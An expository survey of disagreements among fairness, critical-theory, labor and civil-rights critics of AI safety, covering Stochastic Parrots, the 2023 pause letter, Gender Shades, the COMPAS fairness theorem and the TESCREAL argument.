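# How fairness, critical, labor and civil-rights critics of AI safety differ among themselves

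## Who the critics are and what they are said to believe

AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to prevent catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Its best-known concern is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to very large numbers of people, and existential risk is the extreme case of extinction or permanent collapse. AI ethics is a looser label for work on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems in use, such as software that screens job applicants or scores criminal defendants.

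Many people who work on the social effects of AI object to the attention that catastrophic risk receives. These critics include fairness researchers, critical theorists, labor organizers, civil-rights lawyers, and some people who accept part of the argument that AI poses catastrophic risks. Journalists and opponents often treat them as if they all share one set of beliefs.

Häggström (2024) writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the two fields differ mostly in emphasis. Safety researchers mainly ask what happens once machines can rival humans for control, while ethics researchers mainly study bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself nearer the safety side, reports that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, admitted he had recently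 thought the two terms were more or less synonymous before learning that the two communities "despise each other".

The labels "safety" and "ethics" are both disputed. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that if "safety" refers only to extinction, then biased police software is not a safety issue, even for the people it misjudges. "Ethics" is also misleading, because much AI safety work draws on two ethical positions: effective altruism, a movement and strand of moral philosophy about doing the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive today. The usual substitutes, "near-term" and "long-term", are flawed too. Discrimination will not go away soon, and Häggström would drop both terms because many experts now expect the decisive breakthrough within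 years. Even "existential" has a second meaning, since some ethics researchers use it for threats to the existence of a particular person or community. *AI Risks* (2023), on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, recommends using vocabulary to help identify who is speaking, since one faction talks about safety and others about ethics, security or economics.

### How the picture of two camps formed

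In June 2016 Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of technology at Microsoft, published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016) in the New York Times. Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had warned of machines smarter than humans, and their warnings had led to conferences and millions of dollars in funding. Crawford called this worry "a distraction" from existing problems. Google's photo app had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had found that widely used software for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. Crawford wrote that affluent white men might fear an artificial "apex predator", but for people who already face bias "the threats are here". That October Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor, made the argument to scientists in Nature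 with *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016).

Crawford called the photo errors "fundamentally a data problem" and said engineers had trained the software on too many white faces. Later critics put far more of the blame on the companies.

The next landmark was a paper at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main venue for fairness research since 2018. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models, systems that learn to predict text, could be too big. They objected first to the environmental harm, citing an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. Second, they argued that text from the internet over-represents dominant and often bigoted views, and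 that developers were collecting more of it than anyone could document. Third, they argued that a model trained only on the form of language has no access to meaning, so good scores on comprehension tests mislead researchers and fluent output misleads everyone else. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability without reference to what they mean.

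Bender and colleagues wrote about GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and the risks they set out do not include loss of control. Their paper became famous partly because of events at Google, where two of the four co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had worked on AI ethics. Both told UW News, in *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021), that the company had fired them. Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation.

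The two lines of argument came into conflict in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The signatories asked whether society should risk "loss of control of our civilization", but they also shared several demands with ethics researchers, including audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm. The letter opened by stating that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and the first source in its first footnote was "Stochastic Parrots".

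The open letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, and the paper's four co-authors answered within days through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. According to the summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms of "so-called AI" exist now and come from the acts of people and corporations. The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the harms they put first: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power in a few hands. In a passage reposted by the digital-ethics writer Axbom (2023), they described the institute behind the letter as longtermist, called it dangerous to "distract ourselves" with imagined utopias or apocalypses,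 and wrote that accountability lies with the builders of AI, not with the artifacts. Mitchell told Reuters more bluntly that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports the institute's defenses. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, argued that a citation claims only that the cited people endorse that one sentence. The citation fails even by that standard, because the sentence assumes the human-competitive intelligence that Bender and colleagues deny. The institute gave a better answer on its question-and-answer page, which acknowledged discrimination, damage to workers and concentrated economic power as real harms.

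Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a University of Connecticut professor whose work the letter also cited, took a third position that got less notice. She agreed with parts of the letter but objected to its use of her research. She had argued that AI well short of human ability could already worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. She took existential risk seriously but thought the letter was wrong about where that risk comes from.

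Two months later, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Critics could now ask what the people building the most advanced systems stood to gain from the warning they had signed.

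### The seven claims

Bristow and colleagues present this picture as a caricature in order to challenge it. They call the camps "Ethics" and "Alignment", capitalized to mark them as stereotypes. The seven claims below, which outsiders usually attribute to the critics, come from their portrait of Ethics and from the grievances and disagreements they describe alongside it. The claims are worded as someone who holds them might accept.

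1. Present harms come first. AI systems already cost people work, credit, privacy and liberty, and those people have first call on researchers and lawmakers.
2. The root cause is power, not machines. Companies and governments choose what to build and whom to use it on, so the remedy is to make them answerable.
3. AI's abilities are oversold. Vendors and enthusiasts present text prediction and pattern matching as thought, and the public believes them.
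4. Loss of control is not a realistic danger. Nobody has shown how real software would escape human command, and the scenario belongs to science fiction.
5. Extinction talk distracts from present harms. Attention, money and legislative time are limited, and speculation about the end of the world uses them up.
6. That talk serves AI companies. A firm that warns of its product's terrible power advertises that power, and wins a seat where governments write the rules.
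7. The ideas behind AI safety discredit it. The movement grew out of longtermism and related philosophies that undervalue living people, and its priorities show it.

Bristow and colleagues accept some of this. They place present harms, social causes, hype and the refusal of longtermism in the stereotype, and they report distraction as one of Ethics' complaints. But they treat disbelief in uncontrollable AI, claim 4, as a real difference between the communities and arguably one of the deepest. They also assert claim 6 themselves, saying that talk of existential risk helps technology companies with publicity, recruitment, investment and regulation. They dispute that the beliefs come as a set and that two sets are enough. They withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot always trace a view to a person who holds it, and they do not count how many people hold each view.

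Each claim has real proponents. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, represents claim 1 in the institute's *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Is Already Stirring Debate*, where she raises concerns about falling wages, environmental damage and community health. For claim 2, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) conclude from the history of technology, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. "Stochastic Parrots" is the standard text for claim 3. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and co-founder of AI Now, gave claim 4 its most quotable form when she dismissed existential risk as a "ghost story", a remark Häggström quotes and disputes. Crawford stated claim 5 in 2016. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* begins its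 case for claim 6 with the observation that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it.

Critics make claim 7 with varying force. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, describes longtermism as the main "ideological instrument" with which big AI companies launder their reputations. Émile Torres, a former longtermist, went further in an interview with Boyle (2023) for *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate*, likening longtermism's principles to those once used to justify mass murder. Torres also told Popular Science, in *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, that longtermists created the problem they now fear. In Torres's account, they promoted general AI as a savior, billionaires and companies took up the idea, and the speed of progress then alarmed the longtermists.

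None of the seven claims entails the others. A critic may think loss of control is quite possible and still believe that talk about it takes resources away from more urgent work. Companies may also profit from a true warning. Claim 6 has a mild version and a strong one, and critics do not always say which they mean. Bristow and colleagues give the mild version, that well-meaning academics can serve corporate interests without intending to. Häggström objects to the strong version, the "conspiracy theories" in which people raise safety concerns on purpose to divert attention. Bristow and colleagues answer claim 7 by separating the general concept of AI safety from the particular conception that longtermists gave it, which a critic can reject while keeping the general concept.

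Häggström thinks claim 4 should settle most of the dispute. He argues that moving resources elsewhere makes sense if existential risk is imaginary, and that calls to stop discussing it are a mistake if it is real. He has a point about the calls for silence but is less convincing about priorities. Someone who accepts a small chance of catastrophe must still decide how much it should weigh against injuries happening now, and the probability alone does not decide that.

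A person or group may state any of the claims, state it with conditions, deny it, or say nothing about it. Whittaker states claim 4. A group of researchers writing in Noema state it with conditions. They consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely but "not an impossibility", and they accept that misuse of lesser AI could cause massive death. A union that asked lawmakers to guard against loss of control would deny the claim outright. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, holds claim 1 with a condition. Its work concerns present and near-future problems, but in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) it takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, the sole focus.

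The most common response to claims about superintelligence is to say nothing, and it is also the easiest to misread. A lawyer suing over a hiring algorithm has no reason to mention superintelligence in the complaint, and Bender and colleagues had no reason to mention it in a paper about the costs of large language models. This silence is neither agreement nor disagreement, so safety advocates who take it as denial and critics who count it as support are both guessing.

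### Five overlapping groups

Machine-learning fairness researchers measure how AI systems treat different groups of people, and many of them publish at the FAccT conference. Critical theorists examine the ideas and interests behind AI, as do scholars of science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use science and technology. Labor organizers focus on how AI affects jobs, pay and surveillance at work. Civil-rights lawyers and their organizations use anti-discrimination law against agencies and firms that deploy AI.

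The fifth group consists of critics who, like Dori-Hacohen, accept part of the case for catastrophic risk. Its members share this belief rather than a profession, so a fairness researcher or a union official can belong to both this group and their original one.

Gebru's work shows how far the others overlap. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini published "Gender Shades", an audit of commercial software that guesses gender from photographs of faces. With Torres she wrote an essay on the ideologies behind general AI, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL. With Adrienne Williams and Milagros Miceli she wrote an essay on the low-paid workers who label and filter the data that AI companies depend on. She goes beyond criticism in *Timnit Gebru*, a podcast interview from the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that focuses on how to build useful and just machine-learning tools while refusing harmful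 ones.

Gebru counts as a fairness researcher for her audit, "Gender Shades", and as a critical theorist for her essay with Torres. Her essay on data workers puts her close to the labor organizers. She has argued at length for claim 7, that AI safety's ideas discredit it. But the error rates in "Gender Shades" don't depend on that claim, and citing them doesn't commit a researcher to a position on longtermism.

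## Machine-learning fairness researchers

Fairness researchers study unequal treatment quantitatively. Some define fairness as a mathematical condition and work out what follows from it. Others test commercial products and publish the error rates for each group.

### Auditing a product

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photo of their face. They first checked two existing sets of test photos. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, so a product could fail badly on darker-skinned women and still score well on either.

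So they built a new set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because they ranked high for the share of women in parliament. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker, and found these error rates:

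| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that reported only the first column could claim about 90% accuracy. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but at least 61% of the errors.

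Buolamwini and Gebru also considered whether poor photographs explained the gap. The South African portraits had consistent lighting and poses and covered the widest range of skin types, yet Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in them and nobody else. The audit could not establish the cause. Skin tone might matter in itself, or it might correlate with face shapes and ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

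### Why measures of fairness conflict

The field's best-known theorem came out of the dispute over COMPAS, the software for predicting reoffending that ProPublica investigated. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, denied that the unequal false alarms showed bias. It argued that the high-risk label was equally reliable for Black and white defendants, since about the same share of those labelled went on to reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no software can give equally reliable labels and also have the same rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders in each group.

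The proof needs four quantities for each group. The base rate, p, is the share of people who reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of high-risk labels that turn out correct. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the software labels low-risk, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high-risk. Simple arithmetic ties them together:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

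Suppose software predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A 500 people will reoffend, and in group B 200 will. In both groups the software misses 30% of reoffenders, and 70% of its high-risk labels are correct. In group A it therefore labels 500 people high-risk, 350 correctly and 150 wrongly. Since 500 people in group A will not reoffend, the false positive rate is 30%. In group B it labels 200 people high-risk, 140 correctly and 60 wrongly. Since 800 people in group B will not reoffend, the false positive rate is 7.5%. Someone who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A as in group B.

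An engineer can equalize the false positive rates, but only by making another measure unequal. To lower group A's rate to 7.5% while keeping its labels 70% correct, the software would have to miss 82.5% of group A's reoffenders. If the miss rate stayed at 30%, about 90% of group A's labels would be correct, against 70% in group B, and a judge would have to read the same label differently for each group. All three measures can be equal only if the groups' base rates match or the labels are never wrong.

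In the Florida court records that ProPublica released, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, if COMPAS's high-risk labels were equally reliable for both groups and it missed the same share of reoffenders in each, its false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS actually missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

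Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) reached a parallel result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. Except in special cases, if a score is calibrated, the average score of reoffenders, of non-reoffenders, or both will differ between the two groups.

Chouldechova then calculated how the errors would affect sentencing. If a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, people in group A who would never have reoffended serve an average of 2.7 months more than their counterparts in group B. If the label instead brings help, such as support services, group A's extra labels may be an advantage. Arithmetic cannot determine which errors a court should tolerate, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

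### What the method commits a researcher to

A researcher who audits a system assumes that outsiders can measure its effects and that evidence of harm is a reason to repair the system or stop using it. But more accurate face analysis is of little use to someone who objects to the technology at any level of accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru also wrote that accountability should include consent and redress, which their audit did not cover.

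The method doesn't settle claims 4 to 7. IBM's 34.7% error rate is not evidence about whether people could lose control of a future system. Two researchers could disagree about all four claims and still get the same error rates from the same photographs.

### The objection that mathematics ignores society

Some of the strongest criticism of fairness mathematics comes from inside the field. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argued that computer scientists commit an "abstraction error" when they treat fairness as a property of software apart from its social setting. One of its five authors, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, had co-edited the conference proceedings in which "Gender Shades" appeared.

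"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five traps, all of which can arise with courtroom software. In the framing trap, researchers check the risk score but leave out the judge, who may follow it for some defendants and ignore it for others. In the portability trap, a county adopts a tool built for a different court or decision. The formalism trap is to expect a formula to capture everything people mean by fairness, including a defendant's right to contest the result. The ripple effect trap is to forget that a tool changes the people around it, as when judges start to defer to it. The solutionism trap is to overlook that the best remedy may be something other than software, such as detaining fewer people before trial. Software developers outside universities also use the list, which appears in UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems*.

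This criticism doesn't refute Chouldechova's theorem, which supports part of it. If reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible, passing one mathematical test cannot be enough to show that a system is fair. The framing trap is a more serious objection, because the formula takes the base rate as given. That rate counts the reoffending that ends up in official records, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51% is partly a measure of policing.

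Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) quantified a related complaint in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*. They collected all 535 papers from the first four years (2018 to 2021) of FAccT and AIES, another leading AI ethics conference, and classified 526. Two people independently read 91% of the papers and agreed closely.

Only 52% of the papers dealt with an existing application or with particular people. Forty percent did not mention AI affecting some groups worse than others, and another 31% mentioned it only in passing. Between 2018 and 2021, the share that did not mention these unequal effects fell from 61% to 29%, while the share that dealt with them in substance rose from 12% to 37%.

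This result follows partly from the definitions. Birhane and colleagues counted a paper as abstract if it treated fairness mainly as mathematics, so a theorem could count as abstract even if a court found it useful. They also did not measure whether any of the papers led to real-world change.

Birhane and colleagues argue that many researchers working on COMPAS took ProPublica's data and made the predictions fairer without asking where the data came from or whether better prediction would help the people in it. They think such fixes can do harm, because they make the problem look solved and leave the system of punishment as it was. Some critics go further and call bias research a diversion.

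One of the few papers that Birhane and colleagues judged inadequate was a mathematical model of affirmative action in college admissions by Sampath Kannan, Aaron Roth and Juba Ziani. The three had acknowledged that the model did not account for "past inequity". Birhane and colleagues replied that a study of affirmative action that leaves out history could end up supporting the racism the policy was meant to correct.

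Defenders of measurement argue that it leads to remedies. In a passage of "The Ethical Algorithm" that Scheffler quotes, Michael Kearns and Roth, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that stopping algorithms from misbehaving will take better algorithms, including ones that help regulators and watchdog groups monitor the rest. "Actionable Auditing", a 2019 follow-up to "Gender Shades" by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, offers some evidence that measurement helps. All three companies audited in "Gender Shades" had released new versions of their systems, and errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's system, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified about 31% of them.

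That is a strong case for naming companies in public, but a weaker answer to Birhane and colleagues, because the remedy was a more accurate product. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that American police face-recognition networks already covered at least 117 million people, and someone who objects to those networks will not be reassured that they are now more accurate for everyone. Still, Birhane and colleagues cite the finding about Black women's faces as landmark evidence of harm, and their own paper is also an audit, with categories, counts and a measure of agreement between readers.

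### From fairness to AI safety

Fairness researchers have responded to AI safety in several ways, including outright rejection. Raji co-wrote "The Fallacy of AI Functionality", about products that do not work as sold, but has also used safety researchers' own categories. Arvind Narayanan, who has studied bias in language data, co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", which disputes much of the case that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

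*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is a founding text of modern safety research, and its first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. It defines an accident as a case where designers had a goal in mind but the system they built produced harmful and unexpected results. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the earlier paper's categories of accident with real failures.

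One category is safe exploration, or preventing harm while a system is still learning. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognize a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on operators but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could override the car but was not ready to do so in time. Both companies had a human in charge, as safety researchers would want, but ordinary human lapses made that safeguard fail.

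Another category is negative side effects, which Raji and Dobbe doubted are always unintended. They pointed to Netflix, which released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations and canceled the contest after a privacy lawsuit. They thought Netflix might not have done so if its subscribers had lacked legal protection. They also included harms that happen before anyone uses a system, such as poor pay for the people who label its data.

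The third category, scalable oversight, covers goals that are too vague or take too many resources to check often. The University of Texas M. D. Anderson Cancer Center spent $62 million over five years on a cancer adviser built with IBM Watson. Privacy law kept the system from using patient records, so it learned from official guidelines and published studies. Its advice was often too general to help, and the center shut the program down before doctors had enough confidence to use it on patients.

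Raji and Dobbe accept that AI safety is a real subject and find its vocabulary useful but too narrow. They want safety researchers to study engineering practice and real cases, and to give the people affected a say in what counts as safe. The cases show that a safety measure can work as designed and still protect nobody. But three or four cases cannot show how often accidents have organizational causes, and Uber's software did fail. Dobbe later repeated the criticism of narrow vocabulary in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). He was replying to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

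Other fairness researchers, most clearly Roth, now work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In 2018 he co-wrote a paper on "fairness gerrymandering", where a system looks fair to women and to Black people taken separately but not to Black women. In fall 2026 he taught a course on the mathematical foundations of AI alignment at the University of Pennsylvania, according to his own page. That spring, students in Kearns's course there, *Ethical Algorithm Design*, were still reading about COMPAS and the Kleinberg theorem.

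He also brought his concern with overlapping groups to alignment. Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people which of two responses they prefer, then adjusting the model to give preferred responses more often. A model that does well on average can still serve a minority badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a training method with a guarantee for every group on a list, even when one person belongs to several groups and can receive only one answer.

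The researchers tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees. They measured distortion, which is the benefit a group would get from the best single policy for everyone in it, divided by the benefit it actually gets. A standard method had a distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, so the best policy would have given that group 28% more benefit. The new method reduced the distortion to 1.08. The developer has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, and critics like Selbst and colleagues would want to know how the developer chose them.

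In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), Collina, Goel, Roth and colleagues asked whether a user can get good advice from several AI systems when none of them fully shares the user's interests. For example, a doctor might consult several AI advisers, each biased toward one drug company's products. If every company has an adviser in the market, the biases cancel out in the average of the advisers' goals. They proved that when some weighted mix of the advisers' goals comes close to the user's, competition for the user can benefit the user as much as one perfectly aligned adviser would.

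They tested the assumption with 100 variations of a chatbot prompt. The best mix matched a set of target judgments more closely than the best single version, with about half the error on ethical questions and over 70% less on film ratings. They call the model highly stylized, and it assumes that the user makes the best possible use of all the advice.

Chouldechova has also worked on AI safety, with collaborators including Solon Barocas, a scholar of discrimination law and data. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Testers often report the share of attacks that succeed and conclude that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many such comparisons are unsound because the tests define success differently or measure it badly. Fairness researchers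 gave COMPAS similar scrutiny, which could as easily make safety claims more trustworthy as weaken them.

Ideas from fairness research have reached people outside the field. Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses attempts to remove bias from language software as evidence that nobody can define alignment once and for all. Engineers deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", and had to decide for themselves which was a stereotype. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also cites the Kleinberg theorem.

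### The seven claims in fairness researchers' own texts

Buolamwini and Gebru document a present harm but do not rank it against any future one, so they do not make claim 1, that present harms come first. Birhane and colleagues do make it, warning that abstract questions, such as threats from "super-intelligence", could draw attention away from harms to actual people. This is also a mild version of claim 5, the distraction claim, because they worry about what scholars choose to study and do not accuse anyone of using extinction to change the subject. Roth and his co-authors moved from bias to alignment without treating the two as competing priorities.

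Birhane and colleagues also make claim 2, that the root cause is power. Raji and Dobbe qualify it by counting engineering mistakes among the causes too. Collina and colleagues accept part of it in an alignment paper, where they cite AI companies' incentives as one reason AI systems may not serve their users. Chouldechova's 2017 paper does not address the claim.

The audits support a narrow form of claim 3, that AI's abilities are oversold. Companies advertised facial-analysis software without mentioning its error rates for some customers, and IBM's cancer adviser fell far short of its promise. But Microsoft's facial-analysis software made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so an audit can find a product unfair without showing that it doesn't work.

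None of these papers states claim 4, that loss of control is not a realistic danger. Raji and Dobbe do not discuss it. Collina and colleagues come closest to denying the claim, because they say that aligning a model is hard and consider a future in which AI systems train other AI systems. But the harm in their model is bad advice, and nobody loses the power to switch the advisers off.

Claim 6, that extinction talk serves AI companies, does not appear in the papers. Birhane and colleagues make an argument similar to claim 7, that the ideas behind AI safety discredit it. They object that Western moral philosophy looks for universal principles and treats the privileged white man as the standard person. But they are criticizing a much older tradition than longtermism, and they direct the complaint mainly at their own field.

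## Critical theorists and scholars of science and technology

The social scientist Jenna Burrell thinks fairness researchers focus too narrowly on whether software distributes money or opportunities evenly between groups. She asks when people should let software decide at all, and what they give up if they do. When an algorithm rejects a loan application, for example, the applicant may have nobody to argue with, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for every group.

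In 2024 Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, edited a special issue of the journal First Monday on ideology and power in AI. They discussed it in a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). Many of the papers had been hard to publish. Metcalf recalled that earlier reviewers had discouraged authors from writing explicitly about power, or had found their work too negative about the field.

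Critical theorists and scholars of science and technology make arguments about who owns AI, how the word "AI" misleads people, where the ambition to build general AI came from, and whether to refuse the technology. A person can accept one of these arguments without the others, though readers often treat them as one. The theorists and scholars also disagree with each other.

### Who owns AI

In 2016 Crawford blamed Google's photo errors on unrepresentative data, but her 2021 book "Atlas of AI" covered mines, warehouses and energy. She visited a lithium mine in Nevada, because rechargeable batteries need the metal, and an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where software sets the pace of work. She concluded that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". Even with better training data, it would still consist of natural resources and human labor and mostly serve those who can afford to build it.

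*Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from the AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded, applies the argument to chatbots and AI agents. It compares them with older software for banking, hiring and criminal justice, and finds the same commercial incentives and many of the same failures. The report draws on more than a decade of evidence that these systems give power to whoever deploys them and make the people they are used on less secure.

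This is claim 2, that the root cause is power, and it doesn't depend on how capable AI is. Software that screens tenants gives landlords more power over them whether it predicts well or badly. For the same reason, claim 2 can't settle claim 4, that loss of control is not a realistic danger. A company could use a system to gain power over its workers and later lose control of the system. AI Now also works on military and nuclear uses of AI, where failures could be catastrophic.

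Marxists add that who owns AI now matters to the whole economy. Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI* cites an estimate by S&P Global economists that investment in data centers and related technology accounted for 80% of the growth in American private domestic demand in the first half of 2025. Only a handful of companies made that investment.

In *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril questioned whether public ownership would solve the problems with AI. He raised the idea with Alex Williams, who with Nick Srnicek had once called on the left to demand "full automation". Williams said that the public would have to control the technology, presumably through the state. Kayser-Bril thought this less radical than it sounds, since European governments controlled radio and television until the late 1980s. But Williams now regards the AI industry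 as a financial enterprise first, and Kayser-Bril suggested that a publicly owned AI industry might be less like nuclear energy than like nuclear waste.

### How the word "AI" misleads

In a 2023 commentary, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, argued that even fierce debates about AI help to establish it as a single thing. People who debate whether AI will save or ruin the world agree that there is an "it" to debate, and that agreement makes further investment easier to justify. Suchman doesn't deny that the techniques exist, but she wants critics to describe particular systems, including who runs them and what they do to people.

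COMPAS turned questionnaire answers and a criminal record into a score, while a chatbot predicts text. A county official who thinks of both as "AI" may trust the score too much because the chatbot is fluent.

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who names Suchman as a main influence, summarizes the argument in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*. She describes "AI" as a marketing term that helped its creators raise money and gain power out of proportion to what they had built. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she cited historians who found that the mathematician John McCarthy coined the term when he wanted a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, also treat "AI" as a political concept that mobilizes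 people, and they study how influential technology commentators use it in public.

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats and inflates a technology's sales claims. Such critics accept the seller's promise that a product will transform society but predict that the change will be terrible, so they too tell the public that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the word to predictions that general AI will launch nuclear weapons or turn people into paperclips.

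STS scholars have studied hype for more than 20 years through the "sociology of expectations," according to a post for 4S, the field's international society. They have found that excitement about an innovation attracts money, pushes people to act faster and hides who holds power.

Vinsel and Suchman both support claim 3, that AI's abilities are oversold. The idea of criti-hype also explains how extinction talk could serve AI companies, as claim 6 holds, without anyone intending it. But the term applies only if the companies' sales claims are false, so a critic who uses it needs separate evidence about what the systems can do. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna try to supply such evidence in their book "The AI Con".

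Vinsel's complaint also covers many critics of AI. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, which summarizes an essay he wrote in 2024, he objects to progressive academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology and then study whatever is newest, much of which is not yet in wide use and so cannot be causing much harm. His advice is a version of claim 1, that present harms come first, but addressed to the critics themselves.

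### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the First Monday special issue. They wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build general AI even though, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out, nobody agrees on what general AI is.

Torres told Hendrix that the usual explanation, profit, is at most half the story. A fossil fuel company pursues profit, and little else needs explaining. Google, Microsoft and Amazon likewise invested in AI laboratories to make money. But in Torres's view the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted something else first, and seven related ideologies supplied it. The acronym takes their initials in rough order of age:

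| Ideology | Central belief |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically, for example by living indefinitely or gaining new senses |
| Extropianism | An early and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism, committed to growth and self-improvement without limit |
| Singularitarianism | Machines will soon improve themselves so fast that ordinary history ends, and people should help to bring this about safely |
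| Cosmism | Humans will merge with machines and spread through space |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better, and should apply this above all to superintelligent AI |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good with limited resources |
| Longtermism | People in the far future count as much as people alive today, and there could be vastly more of them |

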